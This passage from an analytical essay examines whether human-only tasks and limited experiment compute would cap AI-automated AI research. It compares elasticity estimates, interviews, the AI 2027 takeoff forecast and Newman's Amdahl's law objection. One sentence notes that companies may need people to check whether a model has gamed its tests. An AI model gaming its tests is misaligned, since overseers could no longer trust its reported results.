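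That paper explains what each elasticity would imply but does not estimate it. Jones and Tonetti call human tasks "weak links" because, when σ is below 1, the scarcest task caps total output. Their evidence that σ is below 1 comes from US spending on computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power were a good substitute for everything else, that share should have risen.

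They then ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well. Infinite productivity in all software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at their preferred 0.3. Infinite productivity in work that accounts for a third of GDP, roughly their estimate for everything a person could do remotely at a computer, would raise GDP by only 18%.

These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Its exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead of 1/(1 − σ), so it leaves out what the freed workers would produce in other jobs. If they could all move to the remaining two thirds of the economy and be as productive as the people already there, the 18% would become nearly 80%. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the smaller figure may be a fair guide to the first few years, but it is probably too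 low over several decades.

In the growth model that Jones and Tonetti use for their long-run simulations, workers can move between tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether 3% of tasks stay human forever or AI eventually does all of them, so growth data from the near future could not show which was true.

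Their fast scenario shows that weak links delay an explosion until AI has taken over nearly all of them, but don't rule it out. Much of the disagreement is about how soon that will happen. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows, and so expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

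An AI company also differs greatly from an economy, since software may be 2% of GDP but is a far larger part of AI research. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's two co-authors, applies the same reasoning to research alone in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and that machines already account for a third of research spending. If AI became infinitely good at everything machines do and also took over 90% of what human researchers do, research could go at most 225 times as fast. If it took over only 25% of the human tasks, the limit would be 4 times as fast.

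The 225x figure comes from the same ceiling formula. People account for two thirds of spending, a tenth of that is one fifteenth, and 15 squared is 225. But here the laboratory reallocates money instead of staff. It uses what it saves on automated tasks to hire more people for the remaining tasks, at the same wage. A laboratory with many good applicants could do that, but an AI company looking for people with excellent research taste might be unable to hire ten times as many at any price.

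### Redesigning tasks around a shortage

Assuming a fixed list of tasks often makes bottlenecks look harder to avoid than they are. When something becomes scarce, people look for ways to need less of it. A company short of code reviewers can have AI write more automated tests, split programs into parts that are easier to check, or let small changes through without human review.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this. Its tasks never change, but people invent new procedures for doing them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, checking that code works could remain essential to AI research after people stop reading the code. Such a change lowers m without affecting σ. If checking made up half of the human-only work and AI took it over, m would fall from 10% to 5% and, at σ = 0.5, the ceiling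 would rise from 100x to 400x.

It also means that substitution is easier over a year than over a week. If half of a company's reviewers left tomorrow, its work would probably slow at first and then recover as the staff reorganised it. This kind of adjustment may partly explain the jump in code output at Anthropic, which was too large for fixed proportions unless most of the extra code was padding. Davidson and colleagues find something similar for the whole economy, where fast enough automation of new tasks can offset the slowdown from tasks that humans still do.

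Redesign can also add work. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, a new task could easily reduce output because it is one more possible bottleneck. Companies that hand research to AI may need people to investigate suspicious results or check whether a model has gamed its tests, which few of them had to do before. If such work grows faster than AI learns to do it, m could rise even as AI gets better at all the original tasks.

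Required human steps leave less room for redesign. If a law requires a person to approve each large training run, the company can plan fewer, larger runs, but it cannot have an AI approve them instead.

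## Computing power for experiments as a second limit

Even if a company automated every task in AI research, removed every required human step and could run unlimited automated researchers, it would still need chips and time to test their ideas. Full-size training runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A company can avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, but nobody knows how far this can go.

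Experiments already take up most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training runs of its products. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. These figures don't prove that a shortage of chips holds research back, since a company with plenty of chips would probably find experiments to run on them.

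### What a shortage of chips does to the human step

A required human step reduces the speedup from AI less when experiments also have to wait for chips. Suppose the company with the 180-day cycle, whose committee spends ten days on each review, spends 60 of the other 170 days waiting for experiments. AI then makes the remaining 110 days of work 25 times faster, but the company adds no chips.

| What AI makes 25x faster | Cycle with the review | Cycle without the review | Extra cycles per year from removing the review |
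|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 days | 16.8 days | 6.8 days | 147% |
| Only the 110 days without experiments | 74.4 days | 64.4 days | 16% |

How much the company loses during the review also depends on whether its chips keep running. If it has a backlog of approved experiments, it can run them while the committee deliberates and lose almost nothing. If the rule stops all work, the chips sit idle for ten days out of 74, and the company loses about 13% of its computing time, which is its scarcest resource.

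### The ceiling with a fixed number of chips

The CES function from the previous section can also describe how labour and computing power combine. Let C be experiment compute and L research labour, each as a multiple of today's amount, and let α be the weight of compute. The pace of progress in algorithms is then

R = [α × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the compute–labour elasticity, which is a separate number from the task elasticity. Keep C at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and leaves

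Ceiling = (1/α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The exponent is smaller than the 1/(1 − σ) in the ceiling for human-only tasks, because spare researchers cannot turn into chips. With equal weights, the formula gives these speeds:

| Research labour, compared with today | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 4.9x | 10x | 32x |
| 100,000x | 2.0x | 5.5x | 20x | 316x |
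| Without limit | 2x | 5.7x | 32x | No limit |

If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of a half, the three ceilings fall to 1.5x, 2.8x and 7.6x. The Redwood Research formula for labour uplift multiplies powers of labour and compute, so its elasticity is exactly 1 and it has no ceiling.

A low ceiling on progress also reduces a company's gain from automating its last human-only tasks. With a human-only share of 10% and a task elasticity of 0.5, those tasks limit research labour to the equivalent of 100 times today's. At a compute-labour elasticity of 0.71, that much labour makes progress 3.9 times as fast. Automating the remaining human tasks could raise the speed-up to 5.7 times at most.

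The table leaves out the computing power that AI researchers themselves use. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates that cutting a company's compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about 2x slower if people did the research, and about 3.5x slower if AI did it, because the automated company would have to cut both its experiments and its number of researchers.

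### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Tom Davidson discusses this limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He regards it as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress. In its simplest form, the objection is that researchers can make better use of their chips only up to a point, after which progress slows because each new discovery takes more experiments than the last.

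A more precise version of the argument uses an elasticity from economics. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson calculates that, with equal weights, this value would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a company had. He has heard of other economic estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87, which give ceilings from roughly 2 to 100 times the present speed.

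Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Elasticities are hard to measure, and the studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Most studies look only a year or so ahead, and estimates over longer periods are closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since inventing a new way to do research also involves trial and error, some of which requires computing power.

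The studies also count workers without considering how well or how fast they think. Davidson expects smarter and faster researchers to get more from the same chips than a larger number of ordinary ones would. He adds that, in principle, infinitely many AI researchers could calculate an experiment's result in their heads. Nobody could do this in practice, but it means a fixed ceiling cannot be exactly right in the extreme case.

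Davidson next argues that chips matter to research only because they run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms do not allow more of those. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments of this size has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

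He also doubts that the ceilings are so low. With unlimited researchers, a company could design every experiment better, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every layer of its software. He considers a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, so he estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement informed by conversations with researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

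Finally, the objection works only if a shortage of compute limits every route to better AI. A company might avoid the bottleneck by improving the software around a model, for example, or by having AI systems produce better training data.

Davidson concludes that compute probably would not stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He sees little difference between the elasticities in his preferred range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the results already differ with 1,000 times the labour, when progress is 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount that older methods would need to produce an equally capable model.

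### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. The higher the elasticity, the further a company should shift towards compute as researchers become relatively more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore used two methods to compare changes in relative prices with changes in compute per researcher, drawing on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

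| What labour combines with | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes, with no ceiling |
| Experiments near the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 | Nearly fixed proportions, so extra labour adds almost nothing |

Whitfill and Wu's model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is near zero, even unlimited AI labour could not sustain an explosion in software unless ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas would become easier to find, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

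Both results come from the same purchases. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so this looks like a shift towards the cheaper input, as happens when two inputs are good substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is counted in such experiments, the growing share suggests that companies could not easily replace it with researchers' work.

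The data are too weak to decide between these. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier-scale experiments in their data never changes. The second estimate depends on that number, and they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio also conflicts with the later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training.

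Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include product and operations staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They say their main findings survive several checks, but in one of these, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Because that is slightly below 1, it would bring back a ceiling, though a high one of more than 300x with equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

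### The case for experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have got most of what they can from theory and existing data. Formulas built for economies that grow a few percent a year may fail when research labour grows a thousandfold. Many of these formulas also put no limit on parallel work, so in them enough AI researchers could make almost infinite progress in five minutes.

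Even simple assumptions about compute can change the forecast. The returns to research effort measure how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and an explosion requires them to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With an elasticity of 1, that would cut the returns to a third of what they would be if compute did not matter, bringing all of their estimates below 1.

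One proposed test would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how many advances each group makes. Others would measure how well findings from small models carry over to large ones, and how much progress comes from better data. Some of these tests would be very expensive, because checking whether a method works at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run.

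Some evidence suggests that small tests do not always predict results at larger scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a small training size and 26 times less at a size 30 times larger, so a laboratory that ran only the smaller test would have greatly underestimated its advantage. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones. In the experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some improvements already helped small models, while others showed their benefits only as compute grew.

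Ho also sees a limit that more experiments would not remove. If much past progress came from using a few methods in ever larger training runs, progress may slow once those runs stop growing. Ho and Davidson stress different parts of the argument, and their conclusions sound further apart than their estimates are. Ho still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year, which is within Davidson's range of 10–40%.

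Randomly assigning both labour and compute to research teams would test the elasticity most directly. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the evidence they wanted companies to produce. Companies could run a cheaper version by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

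*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published a month later, measures how much more good judgement can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems and up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

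More thinking also seemed to replace some of the computing power used for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, at 53% higher total cost. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A model that could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. When tested on predicting results, models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

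The problems in *TasteVal* are much easier to test than most frontier research. They fit on one chip, and scoring an attempt typically takes under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's compute efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also found no component new to the research literature in 540 solutions from 18 models. Models may therefore be saving compute mainly by choosing and combining known methods well. The study kept the compute budget fixed, so it cannot show how the value of extra labour changes as chips become scarcer.

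*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) varied the chips instead. An automated reviewer scored AI agents' papers slightly lower when the agents had eight H100s (4.26) than when they had weaker A6000s (4.51). The paper concludes that poor experiment design limited the agents, not a lack of compute. That is reasonable for these agents, but better agents would have more ideas worth testing and could make good use of the extra chips.

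### What five researchers expected

Researchers who have worked at AI companies know first-hand how often a shortage of chips delays their projects. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews conducted in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced every employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

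| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Speedup of overall AI progress | Gain in the experimental work from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for three years' worth of progress, 3x for thirty | 5% |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x for five years' worth | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5x to 2x |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 20x for sixty years' worth | 10x |
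| 4 | 10x | 10x for three years' worth, 2.5x to 3.3x for ten | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No figure | 3x for three years' worth, 5x to 10x for ten | 15% to 20% |

Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not help enormously. They disagreed most about how much experiments could improve. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that automated researchers would find more of these.

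They also disagreed about smaller experiments. Coding time often limits these, so abundant labour would make many more of them possible. But some techniques work only at scale. For example, training from human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

In the CES formula with equal weights and fixed compute, 900 times the labour multiplies output by about 4.8 at an elasticity of 0.71 and by about 10 at 0.83. Three of the five interviewees gave figures between 1.5x and 3.3x for the next few years' worth of progress, suggesting a lower elasticity than Davidson's. The comparison is rough because, in the scenario, compute keeps growing and the copies are no smarter than the staff they replace. The interviewers also found the five through their own professional networks and interviewed them before AI agents did much research.

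### The slow corporations argument

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland reach a higher estimate by first asking how much a company would lose with less labour. They imagine three companies that use the same total compute.

| Company | Time to work in | Number of staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One fiftieth of normal | One fifth of normal | Nobody better than today's median |
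| NormalCorp | Normal | Normal | Mixed, as at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50x normal | 50x normal | All as good as the best in the world |

SlowCorp has about a week to work, while NormalCorp has a year. Both have the same amount of compute, so SlowCorp has hardly any time to think about what to run or to learn from the results. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its own time or less. AutomatedCorp has about 200,000 AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big a step as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to speed up progress by at least a similar factor, 10x or more, with a best guess of 20x.

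The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this assumption by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have weaker researchers. To the aliens, an ordinary human laboratory would look like a huge increase in labour. They could argue that their labour was already close to the most their compute could use, but they would be wrong. Without specific evidence that returns start to fall at today's level, Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason to think that people are in a different position.

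Under the CES formula, cutting labour by a factor of 50 and raising it by a factor of 50 change the speed of research by equal factors only when the elasticity is 1. With equal weights, that factor is 7. At an elasticity of 0.71, the cut makes research 14 times slower, but the increase makes it only 3.5 times faster. Someone can therefore expect SlowCorp to be much slower without expecting AutomatedCorp to be much faster.

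Today's mix of staff and chips might also be special, because companies can choose between the two and should spend on both until an extra dollar brings the same progress either way. Neither would then be plentiful, and a large increase in one would soon leave too little of the other. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either input useless, and because companies cannot simply pay for people who think much faster.

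A critic objected that compute grew gradually, which gave researchers time to adapt. SlowCorp would do badly partly because its methods were designed for a company with far more labour. If it had always been short of labour, it would have automated more of its tests and found ways to finish training runs within days. The loss would then be smaller, and so would the predicted gain for AutomatedCorp.

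Other objections are that a thousand research groups working in parallel might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over, and that somebody would have to coordinate them. One critic therefore thought 10x more likely than 20x. However, Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate does not depend mainly on the number of workers. Even if having 50 times as many workers helped only as much as making them about five times as fast, a harsh penalty by the standards of economic studies, AutomatedCorp's researchers would still think 50 times as fast as people. Duplicated work does not reduce that advantage, but waiting for results does, because a six-hour experiment would seem to take twelve and a half days to a researcher thinking at that speed.

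## AI 2027's speedup figures and the Amdahl's law objection

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland published *Takeoff Forecast* alongside *AI 2027*. It estimated how quickly AI would improve once it could do all the coding in AI research. By the end of the forecast, algorithms improve 2,000 times as fast as human researchers could improve them. Under Amdahl's law, that would be impossible if even a thousandth of the work stayed at its old speed. Steve Newman made this objection soon after the forecast was published and later withdrew part of it.

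### How the forecast works

In the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a leading company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, then estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence. They hold computing power fixed, so every gain has to come from better software. For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then divide that time by the progress multiplier, the speedup that AI provides.

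| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5x | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25x | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 250x | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
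| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any person | 2,000x | |

The first three milestones also require that the company be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has researchers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person.

Because the AI improves during each stage, the multiplier rises from one milestone's value to the next. Suppose it rises from A to B by the same percentage with each human-year of work completed. A stage that would take people H years then takes

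(H/A) × (1 − A/B) / ln(B/A)

For the 19-year stage, with A at 25 and B at 250, this comes to 0.30 years. The 95-year stage comes to 0.16 years. Both figures match the medians from the forecast's simulation. Across all three stages, the AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months. The forecast's median for the whole period is about a year.

In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that a 2,000x multiplier compares AI with people at the same stage of research, when both face the same diminishing returns. It therefore does not mean that progress would be 2,000 times as fast as today's. The last stage would take people 95 years partly because the easier discoveries would already have been made.

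### Where the numbers came from

To estimate the time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing important. If it needed new training tasks that took no more computing power than the old ones, they guessed two years. If the tasks needed much more computing power, or if the remaining problem was scientific, they guessed about five years.

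AI 2027 based the 19 years on how much research the previous steps would have taken. It assumed about ten years of human research to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and guessed five more to match the best one. Total research would therefore have grown by half, from 10 years to 15. It defined a superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total research has to grow by half two more times, to 33.75 years, which is about 19 more than the first 15. The result depends heavily on the guess of five years. A guess of one year would have given 2.3 years, and a guess of ten would have given 60. The 95 years come from extending the same formula by roughly one and a half more steps, each as large as the step from the best researcher to the superintelligent one.

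The 5x multiplier for the superhuman coder already allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to become about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and researchers would still have to interpret them. They estimated the multiplier by considering how a company could use almost unlimited coding to get more from its chips. It could, for example, temporarily give them all to its most valuable project. Today a team that went from 20% of the chips to all of them might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With instant coding, it might work five times as fast. The company could also run smaller experiments and stop failed ones sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for each of these gains to get 5.8x, which they rounded down to 5x.

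The same method gave 417x for the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 considered this too high and relied on two other estimates, 26x and 24x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 26x by first assuming that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast, which leaves each researcher a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. They informally polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow them to 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which gives a speedup of about 7x. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8x, but the difference is small compared with the other guesses.) They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and roughly halved the result because copies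 of one AI share the same blind spots.

The 24x estimate starts from the interviews with five AI company researchers described in the previous section, whose answers averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5, which came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two estimates agree closely but are not independent, since both would fall if the friends had overrated the best researchers.

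The later multipliers depend even more on that survey. Its respondents thought progress was 3.25 times as fast with the best researchers' taste in experiments as with the median researcher's. Two more gaps of that size multiply progress by about ten, which turns 25x into 250x. A further factor of eight gives 2,000x. This assumes research taste can keep improving far beyond that of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe choosing better experiments could eventually multiply progress by 1,000 or more, because they see no sharp drop in returns near the top of the human range.

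In December 2025, AI 2027 added a disclaimer that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain, and directed readers to a newer model. The original forecast's published intervals are very wide, with superintelligence arriving anywhere from June 2027 to after 2100, but they are still too narrow because the simulation did not include uncertainty about the multipliers. In the AXRP interview, Lifland called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress, with a combined estimate of one year for the stage after the superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 years in the main forecast.

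### Newman's objection

Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer a simple form of the Amdahl argument in the forecast itself. Critics had told them that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. They replied with the example of an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to 2x. But if researchers learned five times as much from each experiment, they would need only a fifth as many, and so would spend less time on the slow task.

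In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman objected that this treats progress as the product of two factors, the speed of experiments and how well they are chosen. AI research involves many different activities, and he doubts that excellence in one can always make up for slowness in another. For instance, if nobody can tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions are good, he does not see how a company could improve them quickly, however well its other research was going. He also expects AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at coding, too late to help in the early stages. *TasteVal* gives some reason to doubt this timing, since its best model already outdid human experts at choosing experiments, though only on small problems.

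The size of the multipliers strengthened the objection. Newman wrote that Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try just to double a system's speed. He called a forecast of 2,000x "pricing to perfection", because any activity that AI failed to speed up would lower the figure.

In the comments below his post, Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

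A ceiling of 100x would change the forecast less than it might seem. The table applies Amdahl's formula to the forecast's median figures, treating each multiplier as the speedup of the work that AI can help with.

| | As forecast | 1% of the work gets no help | 10% of the work gets no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4.8x | 3.6x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 20x | 7.4x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 72x | 9.7x |
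| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | 95x | 10x |
| Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 10 months | About 2 years | About 12.5 years |

If AI cannot help with 1% of the work, the last multiplier falls by 95%, but superintelligence arrives only about 14 months later. By then, research is going so fast that most of the remaining time is spent on that 1%, which is just over one year of work out of 118 years. If AI cannot help with 10% of the work, the forecast no longer describes a rapid takeoff.

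Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI. Suppose people can finish each of 199 activities in a year but need 100 years for the 200th, and AI is 100 times better at that one. AI could then do in about two years what takes people 100, even if it were only half as good as people at some of the others. Newman replied that human research does not depend on a single long task like this, and asked which task the commenter had in mind.

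### What the milestones include

Ryan Greenblatt replied mainly that, as he reads the forecast, a superhuman AI researcher must by definition match the best people at any task that would otherwise hold research back. An AI that still needed people for Newman's ten unaided activities would therefore not yet have reached that milestone. One *AI 2027* author allowed that such an AI might be worse than people at a few activities, but only slightly.

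Greenblatt also pointed out that matching people is enough if the AI works faster. If the AI is only as good as people at the ten activities and extra copies do not help with them, but it does them 30 times as fast, the ceiling rises from 100x to 3,000x. Newman answered that speed and numbers are of little use when the work is poor, so a huge number of fast AIs that chose experiments badly might achieve very little. Greenblatt agreed that such an AI would be held back but said it would not be a superhuman AI researcher.

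He also argued that Newman had hardly mentioned computing power. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, and assumed that pure mathematics needs no computing power. He would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast, even though it involves many kinds of task, as AI research does. If AI research could not speed up in the same way, he argued, the reason would have to be a shortage of computing power for experiments.

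Greenblatt thinks better researchers could overcome much of that shortage. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as the median one. If an AI surpassed the best employee by twice that gap, it would use computing power 100 times as well as the best employee. The survey behind the forecast suggests a gain of only about 10x, because it puts the gap in research taste between the median and best employees at 3.25x. Neither estimate comes from measured performance, and both depend on the gains continuing beyond the level of any known researcher.

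He suspected that the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel out, but on balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Lifland accepted that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one he and Kokotajlo had answered. But he thought research taste was a general skill that improves results across many activities, and he expected AI's abilities to be less uneven than Newman did. Many people expect AI to master coding long before less well-defined work, because a computer can check whether code runs. Lifland argued that this advantage shrinks as projects get longer. A coding project that takes a person several months has vague goals and few intermediate results that are easy to check. An AI that could complete it would already have learned much of the judgement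 that other research requires.

### From the size of the speedup to its date

Newman responded in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025) that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that much of the work of making better models fell outside that job. Under a broader definition that includes this work, he withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

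That change matters because defining an AI as capable does not make it arrive any sooner. If ten of 200 activities are very hard to automate, they delay the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher rather than slow its work once it exists. If people alone would need 20 years instead of four to get there from the superhuman coder, and the multiplier still rose from 5x to 25x, the stage would take two years instead of about five months.

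Newman also objected to Lifland's argument about long projects, because a superhuman coder that can plan for months and make good decisions with little feedback is already close to general human ability. The company would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help, and until then Amdahl's law would still apply to whatever AI could not yet do. In *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on his blog Second Thoughts, he argued that even the first 5x speedup would require automating much more than 80% of AI research, or using AI to choose experiments better than people do. Automating 80% of engineers' work would not be nearly enough, because progress also depends on computing power and data.

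How long that takes depends partly on what AI research includes. Lifland said the forecast was meant to cover everything researchers and engineers do to make AI better at AI research, but that data collection should probably count separately. Newman wanted someone to list all the activities involved, including any need to consult experts in fields such as health care. Lifland had spent considerable time on such lists while preparing *AI 2027* and did not think it was well spent. Greenblatt thinks expertise from other fields rarely matters, except perhaps for getting data from people. He noted that human researchers need not be great writers to improve a model's creative writing.

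Newman also suspected that large projects take longer than their planners expect. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reasonable criticism, since the forecasts resemble plans. Greenblatt replied that it affects only the human-only times, because an unexpected difficulty would slow both people and AI and leave the ratio between them unchanged. His reply works for difficulties in the research itself, but it would not work for a delay that lasts the same number of days whoever does the research.

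Waiting for feedback from the outside world could be a delay of that kind. In the Second Thoughts essay, Newman gives the example of Waymo, whose driverless cars began honking at one another at night in a San Francisco car park. Apparently nobody at the company had foreseen this, and the problem was discovered only once many cars were using the car park. The forecast leaves almost no time for such discoveries, so AI would have to become superhuman at running a business, for example, without running one for long. Simulations might replace some of this experience, but nobody knows in advance which surprises they would have to include.

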